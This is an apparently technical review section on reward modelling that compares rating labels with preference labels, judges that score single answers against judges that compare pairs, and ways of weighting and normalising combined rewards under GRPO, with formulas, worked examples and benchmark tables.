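Most datasets contain either ratings or preferences, so comparing the two usually also means comparing different prompts and answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) avoids this problem by using both for the same pairs of answers. In the NVIDIA team's dataset, annotators rated two answers to each prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. The same annotators then said which answer was slightly better, better or much better, with no option to call a tie. The team dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no preference on average, which left 7,118 pairs.

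The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5 percent of the time, because a five-point scale is too coarse to record those distinctions.

For the ratings, Wang and colleagues trained a regression model. For the preferences, they tried three versions of the Bradley–Terry loss, two of which use the strength $m$ of the preference (1, 2 or 3). Write $\Delta$ for the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one:

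$$\text{ordinary: } -\log\sigma(\Delta) \qquad \text{margin: } -\log\sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin version, which Meta used for Llama 2, requires a larger score gap when the preference is stronger. The scaled version, which is new, counts a strong preference as if it appeared up to three times in the data. Suppose annotators call A much better than B and the model scores A one point above B. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The margin loss is high even though the model ranks the two responses correctly.

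All the models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. On RewardBench, the ordinary and margin versions both scored 91.5 percent, the scaled version scored 92.7, and regression on helpfulness scored 93.0. Neither kind of label was clearly better once the loss used preference strength.

Wang and colleagues then trained a model on the helpfulness ratings and used it as the starting point for training on preferences with the scaled loss.

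| Training | RewardBench (percent) |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences only | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then pairs derived from the same ratings | 92.9 |
| Preferences, then ratings | 92.2 |

Deriving pairs from the ratings didn't help, so the gain came from the annotators' extra judgments, not the change of loss. The order of the stages also mattered. A Bradley–Terry model's rewards can take any value, and Wang and colleagues suggest that starting from rewards as low as −35 makes it hard to learn ratings between 0 and 4.

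The gain of 0.7 points is small. RewardBench has about 3,000 test pairs, so chance alone can move a score by about half a point. The team also used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint of each model to report, and 42 of the training prompts overlapped with the benchmark. Repeating the two-stage training without those prompts gave 93.3. Finally, the team moved the model's weights further in the direction the preference stage had moved them, which raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

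Training on preferences last also removed the fixed scale from the model's scores. The regression model's scale ran from 0 for an unhelpful answer to 4 for a perfectly helpful one. The final model's rewards on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse answer in its pair. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering data by a quality threshold and Bradley–Terry models for RLHF. RLHF with GRPO would discard the level of the scores anyway.

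### One network with two outputs

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained on both kinds of label at once. Their model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, $h(x,y)$, which serves as a shared representation. A small layer on top, the preference head, computes one overall reward $r(x,y)$. Another, the ratings head, predicts a rating $r_k(x,y)$ for each of several qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. The loss is

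$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ratings}}\Big[\sum_k \big(r_k(x,y) - \varphi_k(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\varphi_k$ is the human or automated rating for quality $k$. The two averages can come from different datasets, so the same answers don't need both ratings and comparisons. The two kinds of label influence each other only through $h$, so the preference head's rewards can vary over any range without distorting the predicted ratings.

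The policy can receive the preference head's reward, the average predicted rating, or the average of the two. All three require the large network to process an answer only once.

With $\lambda$ at 0, this is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Zhang and colleagues used 1 by default and also tried 0.01, 0.1 and 10. At 0.01 the ratings head did slightly worse than a model trained on ratings alone, and at 10 the preference head did slightly worse than one trained on preferences alone. At 0.1 and 1, both heads did better than those models. The coefficient therefore doesn't need careful tuning, at least in this set-up.

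The theoretical case for joint training starts from a bound that links errors in ratings to errors in preferences. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the true scores of two answers, let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the model's predictions, and let $e_A = r_A - g_A$ and $e_B = r_B - g_B$ be its errors. The slope of $\sigma$ is never more than ¼, so

$$\big|\sigma(r_A - r_B) - \sigma(g_A - g_B)\big| \;\le\; \tfrac14\,|e_A - e_B|$$

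The left side is the error in the predicted chance that A wins. Zhang and colleagues bound its average over pairs by $\tfrac14\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{MSE}}$, where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. If scores are typically off by half a point, the MSE is 0.25 and the predicted chance is off by at most 18 percentage points on average.

That constant is slightly too optimistic, because it holds only if the errors on the two answers do not tend to point in opposite directions. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the model scores A half a point too high and B half a point too low. The MSE is 0.25, but the model predicts that A wins 73 percent of the time instead of 50, an error of 23 percentage points. Without any assumption about the errors, the bound is $\tfrac12\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}$, which is 25 points here.

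The bound also works in only one direction. Because constants cancel in comparisons, accurate preferences do not guarantee accurate scores.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that with enough data, joint training lowers the error of both heads, because each rating or preference adds information about the shared network and makes its estimates less variable. This assumes that one network can fit both kinds of label. If raters reward caution and the people making comparisons reward confidence, for example, the shared network has to fit two conflicting standards, which more data will not reconcile.

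In the experiments, joint training raised RewardBench accuracy for both heads:

| Base model | Preference pairs | Source of ratings | Preference head, trained alone → jointly | Ratings head, trained alone → jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | GPT | 68.2 → 72.8 | 50.6 → 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | People | 64.2 → 71.0 | 55.8 → 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | GPT | 76.3 → 79.8 | 76.3 → 80.7 |
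| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | People | 68.5 → 77.8 | 66.0 → 79.9 |

The joint models had more data than either single-label model, which accounts for an unknown part of the gain. A further test with Llama 3.2 3B avoided this problem by deriving the preferences from the ratings. Accuracy still rose by 5.5 points on one dataset and 6.3 on another, whereas Wang and colleagues found no gain from derived preferences. But the ratings-only models in this test scored 51.3 and 50.0 percent, close to chance. Since the derived preferences contained no new judgments, they probably helped a model that was learning poorly to train.

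Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemma 2B on preferences unlike its training data. Adding ratings can help a reward model generalise to such preferences, but how much depends heavily on the test. They trained the models on 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection, and trained the joint model on HelpSteer2's human ratings as well. On new pairs from the same collection, adding the ratings raised accuracy from 72.1 to 76.0 percent. On HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 73.4 to 83.2 percent. On MT-Bench, which contains multi-turn conversations, it rose only from 71.2 to 73.4 percent, and an ensemble of three ordinary Bradley–Terry models did equally well.

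### Learning to score from pairs

Generative reward models can also learn from preference pairs to score single answers, as *PaTaRM* and *IRPM* do. Whether this training is stable depends on how the developer turns each pair into a reward.

In *IRPM*, the judge writes four critiques of the preferred answer and four of the rejected one, each ending in a score. Write $s^w_i$ and $s^l_j$ for the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and $\bar s^w$ and $\bar s^l$ for their averages. Each critique earns

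$$R(s^w_i) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s^w_i > \bar s^l + \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad R(s^l_j) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s^l_j < \bar s^w - \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the preferred answer gets scores of 8, 7, 5 and 8, which average 7, and the rejected answer gets 6, 4, 7 and 5, which average 5.5. If $\delta$ is 0, the critiques that gave the preferred answer a 5 and the rejected answer a 7 each receive a reward of −1, and the other six each receive +1. GRPO then makes critiques like those six more likely. The margin $\delta$ is 0 when annotators called the preferred answer better and 1 when they called it much better, so the strength of the preference also influences the scores.

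A more natural design would reward each critique by the Bradley–Terry probability that its score beats a score from the other group, but IRPM reports that training collapsed with this reward. Suppose every critique gives the rejected answer a 4, and two critiques give the preferred answer a 7 and a 9. Both rank the answers correctly, but their rewards are $\sigma(3) = 0.95$ and $\sigma(5) = 0.99$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small difference into a large one, so training discourages the 7 and encourages the 9. The scores keep moving apart long after the judge has learned which answer is better. The fixed reward of +1 treats both critiques equally, so training stops pushing the scores apart.

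Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem when developing the Thinking Reward Model, which judges generated and edited images. In *Think Before You Score*, they found that a Bradley–Terry reward pushed scores toward the two ends of the scale. They replaced it with a reward that a score earns by beating the other group's average by a set margin. Exceeding that margin does not increase the reward.

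*PaTaRM* similarly compares each score with the other group's average, but gives a reward of 1.2 when the score is on the correct side by up to two points and 1.4 when the margin is larger. With a constant reward of 1.3, its 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training, even though IRPM trained stably with a constant reward. The developers attribute the collapse to the judge exploiting shortcuts that produced only marginal leads. Another possible factor is that a constant reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every score in a group is on the correct side, while a graded reward can still distinguish narrow margins from wide ones. Both successful designs limit how much reward a wider margin can bring.

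Adding a point to every score changes none of these rewards, so a judge cannot learn from the pairs what a score of 7 means. It has to get that from the instructions, its earlier training or ratings. IRPM relies on the instructions and earlier training. PaTaRM adds a round of training in which the model imitates judgments of single answers, which its developers made from preference pairs.

The Thinking Reward Model uses about 48,000 scored examples and is the clearest case here of combining ratings with preferences. People and a stronger model wrote the criteria, judgments and scores for these images, and the reward model learned to imitate them. Bai and colleagues then trained it on about 4,000 pairs, because two edited images can both follow the instructions and get similarly high scores even when one clearly fits the scene better. Training on pairs raised the model's accuracy from 70.1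 to 71.2 percent and from 65.8 to 67.9 percent on two image generation tests, and from 53.0 to 58.2 percent and from 67.8 to 71.3 percent on two editing tests. As in HelpSteer2-Preference, the model was trained on ratings first and then refined with preferences, but here the capped reward removed the incentive to abandon the rating scale.

Two experiments compare judges trained on the same pairs. *PaTaRM* compares its judge with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and *IRPM* also includes a generative judge that reads both answers.

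| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, Qwen3-8B | 86.3 | 70.3 | – |
| PaTaRM, Qwen3-8B | 84.3 | 78.7 | – |
| Bradley–Terry, Qwen3-14B | 89.9 | 70.9 | – |
| PaTaRM, Qwen3-14B | 87.2 | 80.3 | – |
| Bradley–Terry, Qwen3-32B | – | 74.3 | 68.9 |
| IRPM, Qwen3-32B | – | 79.6 | 74.6 |
| Generative judge of pairs, Qwen3-32B | – | 84.3 | 71.1 |

The generative judges do better on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors and ignores style, while the Bradley–Terry models score two or three points higher on RewardBench. Some of the generative judges' advantage comes from writing critiques. In IRPM's experiments, an 8-billion-parameter judge's average on RM-Bench and JudgeBench fell by 2.4 points when it produced only a score.

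### Making a judge's scores and preferences agree

A language model that can both score and compare responses may produce scores that contradict its comparisons. It may give response A a 7 and response B an 8 when it scores them separately, then choose A when it compares them. A developer who uses both outputs as rewards would then train the policy toward B with one and toward A with the other.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge partly for consistency. Each example in its data has both a single-answer judgment and a comparison. The judge first learns to imitate good judgments that follow an explicit rubric. It is then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. Here the outputs are judgments, and the rejected ones reflect irrelevant features such as an answer's length or position.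 Finally, GRPO rewards the judge when its scores and comparisons of the same answers agree.

Adding the last stage, consistency training, raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human verdicts on the PandaLM test set from 74.5 to 76.8 percent. On two other test sets, agreement with the reference verdicts rose by 2.0 and 2.7 points. Leaving out the imitation stage lowered agreement by about as much, so consistency training was useful but not especially important.

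These figures measure whether the judge is right, which consistency does not guarantee. For example, if the judge favours long answers in both modes, its scores and comparisons can agree but still be wrong. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by training the judge against such biases before rewarding consistency. If the method works, a developer could score answers one at a time and expect roughly the same verdicts as from direct comparisons.

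### What single-answer scoring saves and loses

The main advantage of all these models is that scoring each response in a group takes far fewer judgments than comparing every pair. *IRPM* reports that judging took 210 seconds per training step with its own model and 560 seconds with RM-R1, a generative judge that compares pairs. Training IRPM's judge took 22 hours longer, but using it saved 61 hours of policy training.

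A score also applies to each answer on its own, so it doesn't change when another answer is added to the group, and a developer can store and reuse it.

The judge no longer sees the answers together. If answer A mentions a drug interaction that B omits, a judge reading only B has to detect the omission without seeing A. Training on pairs doesn't change this, because the judge still scores each answer separately.

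Judges usually do better when they see both answers, but not always. *PaTaRM* gives a rough measure of the loss from seeing only one, because it also tests its finished judges with both answers in the prompt, without further training. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.3 to 87.0 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 87.2 to 89.7 percent for the larger one. In the IRPM experiment, the judge that read pairs scored 4.7 points higher on RM-Bench but 3.5 points lower on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues' best judge of pairs scored 90.0 percent on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 percent for regression on ratings of the same answers, though they trained it on fewer than 7,000 examples.

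Part of the loss comes from ties. IRPM's judge gave both answers the same score in 8.2 percent of test pairs. Averaging two scores per answer cut this to 2.3 percent, and averaging eight cut it to 0.5 percent. The judge's accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.2 percent with one score to 79.6 with two and 81.4 with eight. But scoring eight answers eight times each takes 64 calls, more than twice the 28 needed to compare every pair once. Scoring each answer twice seems a better choice, since it takes 16 calls and gives more than half of the improvement.

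### Results from policy training

Benchmark accuracy measures how well a reward model scores existing answers, but a policy in training produces new answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The most direct evidence that combining ratings and preferences improves the policy comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained policies with PPO and changed only the reward model. GPT-4o compared the policies' answers to 500 prompts. With 40,000 preference pairs, the policy trained on the two-head model's preference reward won 75.7 percent of comparisons against the policy trained on an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward and lost 23.8 percent. With 400,000 pairs and GPT's ratings, it won 71.3 percent and lost 28.0 percent.

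These margins are large, but the training left out the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Leaving it out favours the more robust reward model, so the advantage might be smaller in a run that includes the penalty.

In the same work, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on one collection of data, took the policy's prompts from another, and measured progress with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgment. Using the preference head alone worked about as well as averaging both heads, so the benefit of the ratings came mostly from shaping the shared network, and adding the predicted ratings to the reward helped little. Averaging two separately trained models was less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues used this average to pick the best of many sampled answers, it did worse than the preference model alone, apparently because the ratings model was weak.

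The policy results in *HelpSteer2-Preference* are more impressive but provide less evidence about combining ratings and preferences. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with REINFORCE, using their best reward model, which had learned from ratings and then preferences. REINFORCE is simpler than PPO and needs no value model. Their version samples four answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average of the other three.

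| Training | Source of the signal | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO | Pairs derived from ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| DPO | Preferences | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| PPO | Older model trained on ratings | 38.2 | 49.3 |
| PPO | Combined reward model | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | Combined reward model | 57.6 | 85.0 |

Changing the algorithm while keeping the same reward model raised the Arena-Hard score by 26 points. The two PPO runs differ by only nine points, and that gap can't be attributed to the labels alone because the older reward model also started from an older version of Llama. The DPO runs support collecting real preferences, since training on pairs derived from ratings made the policy worse than it had been before.

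Policies trained with single-answer judges have performed as well as those trained with comparison judges. *IRPM* trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of four reward models. With the IRPM reward model, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9 to 54.0 percent. That was higher than with the comparison judge RRM, which made 32 comparisons per prompt, while IRPM made eight judgments. Averaging four IRPM scores per answer raised accuracy to 56.6 percent, above the result with RM-R1. Because the four reward models were trained on different data, these results show that a single-answer judge can compete with comparison judges, but not that scoring answers individually is the better method.

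Bai and colleagues report gains on nearly every measure for image generators. Training the generator BAGEL with the Thinking Reward Model raised its score on GenEval, which tests how well a generator follows prompts, from 0.86 to 0.89. In image editing, the reward model gave about the same results as EditScore, a reward model eight times its size. These runs use the fully trained reward model, so they don't separate the effect of the 4,000 pairs from that of the 48,000 scored examples.

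*PaTaRM* includes a more closely matched test, in which reward models trained on the same pairs select answers instead of training a policy. Each model picked the best of eight answers from Qwen3-4B. On AlpacaEval, PaTaRM's choices won 20.0 percent of comparisons with GPT-4.1 nano, compared with 14.7 percent for the Bradley–Terry model's choices and 14.2 percent for random choices. When the answers came from the stronger GPT-4o mini, both reward models' choices won about 59.9 percent.

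The same work also trained policies, and the reward model with the higher RewardBench score produced the worse policy on InfoBench, a test of following detailed instructions. Skywork, a Bradley–Terry model of about the same size with different training data, scores 92.5 percent on RewardBench, compared with 84.3 for PaTaRM's 8-billion-parameter judge. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.7 on InfoBench after training with Skywork and 84.3 after training with PaTaRM. RM-Bench scores matched the policy ranking, with 70.1 percent for Skywork and 78.7 for PaTaRM. A difference of a point or less on RewardBench, such as the gain from combining labels in HelpSteer2-Preference, is therefore weak evidence that a policy will improve.

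## Adding the two rewards with a weight

A developer can also keep the two signals separate until policy training and add them for each answer. Let $p_i$ be the pairwise reward of answer $i$, such as its win rate within the group, and let $a_i$ be its absolute score. The combined reward is

$$R_i = w_p\,p_i + w_a\,a_i$$

The developer chooses the coefficients $w_p$ and $w_a$, called the *nominal weights*. These weights alone don't determine how much each signal influences the policy, because GRPO then converts the sum into an advantage.

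Write $\bar p$ and $\bar a$ for the group means of the two signals, $s_p$ and $s_a$ for their standard deviations, and $s_R$ for the standard deviation of the sum. Standardising each signal on its own, as GRPO does with a single reward, gives $z^p_i = (p_i - \bar p)/s_p$ and $z^a_i = (a_i - \bar a)/s_a$. Leaving out the small constant $\delta$, GRPO's advantage for the sum is

$$A_i = \frac{w_p(p_i - \bar p) + w_a(a_i - \bar a)}{s_R} = \frac{(w_p s_p)\,z^p_i + (w_a s_a)\,z^a_i}{s_R}$$

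The two standardised signals have the same spread, so their relative influence depends on the factors multiplying them, $w_p s_p$ and $w_a s_a$, which are called the *effective weights*. Dividing by $s_R$ scales both signals equally, so Dr. GRPO, which skips this division, has the same balance between them within each group.

The spread of the win rates hardly varies. If a consistent judge compares every pair and declares no ties, then $s_p = \sqrt{(G+1)/(12(G-1))}$, which is 0.37 for a group of four and 0.31 for a group of sixteen. Scores out of ten can have a standard deviation from 0 to 5. The balance therefore shifts from prompt to prompt mainly because the spread of the scores varies.

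The effective weight of an absolute score also depends on its units. Marking answers out of 100 instead of 10 multiplies that weight by ten, even if the judge's opinions are the same. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that stretching the judge's scale doesn't change a win rate within the group, because the win rate depends only on how the judge ranks the answers.

### The same weights in two groups

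Suppose both nominal weights are 1 and the judge's comparisons rank four answers A, B, C, D. In one group the absolute scores are close together, and in another they are far apart.

| Answer | Win rate | Close scores | Advantage | Spread-out scores | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7.0 | +1.20 | 3 | −1.29 |
| B | 0.67 | 7.1 | +0.50 | 5 | −0.22 |
| C | 0.33 | 7.2 | −0.20 | 8 | +1.51 |
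| D | 0 | 7.1 | −1.50 | 6 | 0.00 |

With the close scores, the effective weights are 0.37 for the comparisons and 0.07 for the scores, and the advantages rank the answers in the same order as the comparisons. With the spread-out scores, the effective weights are 0.37 and 1.80, and the advantages rank the answers in the same order as the scores. A developer who set equal weights to get a compromise instead gets a system that ranks answers by the comparisons on some prompts and by the scores on the rest.

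A signal can even work against its own weight. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between each reward in a sum and the resulting advantage. For the absolute score here, it is

$$\mathrm{corr}(a, A) = \frac{w_a s_a + \rho\, w_p s_p}{s_R}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores and the win rates within the group. In the first group $\rho$ is −0.63, and the formula gives −0.50. The update favours answers with lower scores, although the score's coefficient is +1.

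The balance can also drift during training. ArenaRL found that absolute scores bunch together as the policy improves, while rankings stay evenly spaced, so the comparisons gain influence even though the weights are fixed. If all the absolute scores tie, $s_a$ is zero and $s_R$ equals $w_p s_p$. The advantage is then $z^p_i$, so even a comparison reward with a nominal weight of 0.01 produces a full-sized update.

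### Normalising each signal first

The usual remedy is to standardise each signal within the group and only then add them:

$$A_i = w_p\, z^p_i + w_a\, z^a_i$$

The effective weights now equal the nominal ones in every group where both signals vary. MO-GRPO uses this rule with every weight set to 1. Ichihara and colleagues also show that changing a reward's units or adding a constant to it no longer affects the order of the advantages. With weights of one half, the results for the two groups from the table above are as follows.

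| Answer | Close scores | Spread-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| B | +0.22 | +0.08 |
| C | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| D | −0.67 | −0.53 |

Answer C is now first in both groups. In the second group that seems reasonable, since C scored 8 and A scored 3. In the first group C scored only 0.2 points more than A, 7.2 against 7.0, but this gap outweighs A's wins over every other answer. Standardising has made the two groups almost indistinguishable, although scores range over 0.2 points in the first and 5 in the second.

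Whether this is a mistake depends on the judge. If an automatic test always gives the same answer the same score, a difference of 0.2 points may be real. A language model often gives different scores when it grades the same answer twice. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) represents this inconsistency as a random error in each reward, and notes that an error about as large as the true gap can reverse the sign of an advantage. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. In a group of four, an answer whose true score is 0.1 points above the group's average gets an advantage with the correct sign only 59 percent of the time, while an answer 2.5 points above the average almost always does.

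The raw sum happens to give little influence to scores that barely differ, which are the ones most likely to be noise. Normalising the rewards before adding them fixes the balance but removes this protection.

### When small gaps are noise

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses a single reward to test the effect of dividing by a group's standard deviation. The worry, as with ArenaRL's discriminative collapse, is that the division makes noise as large as a real signal when the answers are nearly equal in quality.

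The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without the division, using a Bradley–Terry-style reward. Leaving it out raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7 to 52.6 percent and the score on Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks from 61.1 to 68.1. Omitting the division made little difference on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward. Normalising one reward before adding it to another involves the same division, so a noisy score probably carries the same risk there.

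Right-or-wrong rewards are safer because their spread cannot become very small without disappearing altogether. If $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group pass, the standard deviation is

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) sets out. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) works out the consequence for groups of up to 16: if some answers pass and some fail, the standard deviation is at least 0.24. It also can't exceed 0.5, so dividing by it magnifies one group at most about twice as much as another.

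Finer scales have no such limit. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies language models that recommend items and are rewarded according to how many people named each item. If 40 people responded, a list that matches one person's choice can receive the same advantage as a list that matches everyone's. In one run with this reward, the policy collapsed, and its divergence from the reference policy rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model trained successfully once the researchers controlled the length of the lists, so the collapse was a worst case.

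Win rates are also vulnerable if the judge declares many ties. If the judge calls every pair in a group of eight a tie except one, the winner of that pair gets a standardised reward of +2.0. In a fully ranked group of the same size, the answer that wins all seven of its comparisons gets only +1.53.

One compromise is to divide by a spread measured over the whole batch of prompts. If the two groups in the example make up the batch, the pooled standard deviation of the scores around their group averages is 1.28. Dividing by this puts A first in the close group, with an advantage of +0.63, and keeps C first in the other, with +0.76. This balances the scores and comparisons on average, while a gap of 0.2 points still counts for less than a gap of 5. In *Many Right Answers*, training with fractional rewards kept improving under a batch-level scale, but the per-group scale worked better for a 2-billion-parameter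 model. The compromise is promising for mixing scores and comparisons, though that experiment used only one kind of reward.

### Does the order matter in practice?

Ichihara and colleagues tested separate normalisation on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more within each group. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4o mini compared each policy's translations with those of the untrained model.

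| Training | Accuracy reward | Readability reward | Win rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0 |
| GRPO on the sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6 |
| Dr. GRPO on the sum | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6 |
| Each reward normalised first | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8 |

Trained with GRPO on the raw sum of the two rewards, the policy raised readability by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped writing Japanese. Normalising each reward separately prevented this. The raw sum doesn't always fail so badly. With Sarashina, a Japanese model, GRPO won 66.0 percent of comparisons, compared with 76.8 percent for separate normalisation.

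Noise can cause a large spread. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained a small network to choose among 50 options using three rewards, whose random errors had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO on the sum mostly followed the noisiest reward and was slow to learn from the other two. Summing the raw rewards therefore protects against a noisy signal only when that signal has little spread.

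NVIDIA's *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward within the group, takes a weighted sum, and then adds a step that normalises the sums over the whole batch. This last step keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Unlike GRPO's division within each group, it also preserves some differences between groups. Suppose there are two pass/fail tests and the policy writes two answers per group. In each group one answer fails both tests, while the other passes one test in the first group and both in the second. GRPO on the summed rewards gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both groups. Normalising the tests separately gives −1 and +1 in the first group and −2 and +2 in the second, before the batch step.

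Separate normalisation doesn't break every tie. If three answers get 1, 1 and 0 on one test and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, the sums are equal, so GRPO gives all three zero advantage and the model learns nothing from them. GDPO does the same when the weights are equal, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel. This contradicts Liu and colleagues, who say that GDPO would give nonzero advantages here.

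All the rewards in their experiments are absolute. For tool use, they combined a correctness reward between −3 and 3 with a format reward of 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training | Accuracy (percent) | Correct format (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO on the sum, without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

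The format score of zero is surprising because the first two versions have the same balance between rewards within every group. Liu and colleagues attribute it to unstable training. Another possible cause is that when every answer in a group is equally correct, ordinary GRPO enlarges any difference in format to a full-sized advantage, while the version without the division leaves it small.

On competition mathematics, GDPO combined a reward for the right answer with one for staying under 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on problems from the AIME competition was 55.4 percent before training, 50.2 percent after GRPO and 53.1 percent after GDPO. The share of answers over the limit fell from 85.6 percent to 2.1 percent after GRPO and 0.2 percent after GDPO. GDPO gave the better trade-off, but both methods lowered the model's AIME accuracy.

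The most useful test of the order of operations is more recent. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, trained agents that use tools, combining a reward for completing the task with the share of tool calls that ran without an error. Both rewards are again absolute. The method normalises each within the group and mixes them:

$$A_i = (1-\lambda)\,A_i^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,A_i^{\text{tool}}$$

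Wang and colleagues compared this with adding the same tool reward before normalisation. The table shows overall accuracy in percent on tasks involving mathematics with code (ReTool), charts (OpenThinkImg) and simulated household chores (ALFWorld).

| Task and model size | Task reward only | Added before normalising | Mixed after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool, 4B | 50.4 | 52.5 | 54.7 |
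| ReTool, 8B | 55.1 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| OpenThinkImg, 4B | 44.3 | 46.5 | 49.3 |
| OpenThinkImg, 8B | 49.2 | 49.5 | 52.9 |
| ALFWorld, 4B | 17.8 | 20.9 | 24.3 |
| ALFWorld, 8B | 31.2 | 33.6 | 41.2 |

Adding the tool reward to the raw sum gained 1.9 points on average, while adding it after normalisation gained 5.5. The order of operations therefore mattered more than the extra reward. Some of the advantage may come from the weight, because both versions used the same nominal weight but their effective weights differed. Tuning the raw sum's weight separately might close part of the gap.

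These experiments favour normalising first, but most of their rewards come from automatic checks that return the same result every time for the same response. A language model's absolute score is noisier. Among the systems that use comparisons, Umer and colleagues' General Preference Reinforcement Learning also did better with separate normalisation.

Normalisation also can't make up for a weak signal. In Shen and colleagues' MatrixReward experiments, every method that used absolute scores, including GDPO, did worse than a plain win-rate reward.

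Multiplying the rewards instead of adding them removes the need to choose a weight, because GRPO cancels any constant factor in a product. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* compares multiplying with adding for a quality score and a reward for differing from the other answers in the group. Multiplying gave a length-controlled win rate of 55.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, and adding the normalised rewards gave 53.2 percent, but adding did slightly better on Arena-Hard. A drawback of multiplying scores by win rates is that an answer that lost every comparison would get zero whatever its score.

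### The Open Rubric System

Alibaba's *Open Rubric System*, from February 2026, adds a comparison reward to an absolute one directly. Comparisons handle matters of judgment, such as helpfulness or creativity, and automatic checks handle requirements that a single answer either meets or doesn't, such as a word limit. The reward is

$$R_i = s_{i,\text{ref}} + \gamma \sum_{c} \phi_c(y_i)$$

Here $s_{i,\text{ref}}$ is answer $i$'s score against an anchor from the current group, and $\phi_c(y_i)$ is +1 if the answer passes check $c$ and −1 if it fails. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the nominal weight of the checks.

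The comparison takes several steps. A language model without any special training as a judge first lists the main differences between the two answers. It then writes criteria that fit those differences, guided by a general document on what makes a good answer, and gives each criterion a weight. For each one it gives a verdict from −2 (the answer is much worse than the anchor) to +2 (much better). The system, not the judge, computes the weighted average:

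$$s_{i,\text{ref}} = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sum_k u_k}$$

where $u_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $v_k$ is the verdict. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and verdicts of +1, 0 and −2, the score is $(3 + 0 - 2)/6 = 0.17$. Suppose the prompt also sets a word limit and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The reward is 0.67 if the answer respects the limit and −0.33 if it doesn't.

Failing a check instead of passing it lowers the reward by $2\gamma$. Since the comparison score normally lies between −2 and +2, a $\gamma$ above 2 would mean that no advantage in quality could make up for one failed check. The formula averages the criteria but adds up the checks, so the total from the checks can vary up to four times as much for a prompt with four requirements as for a prompt with one. If every answer in the group passes all the checks, the checks add the same amount to each answer's reward and don't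 affect the ranking.

The comparison can also include absolute rules. Under the published instructions, the judge scores ±100 when only one answer crosses a red line, such as making a serious factual error or breaking an instruction. With four equally weighted criteria, one such score moves the average by 25 points, far more than the checks would at a moderate $\gamma$.

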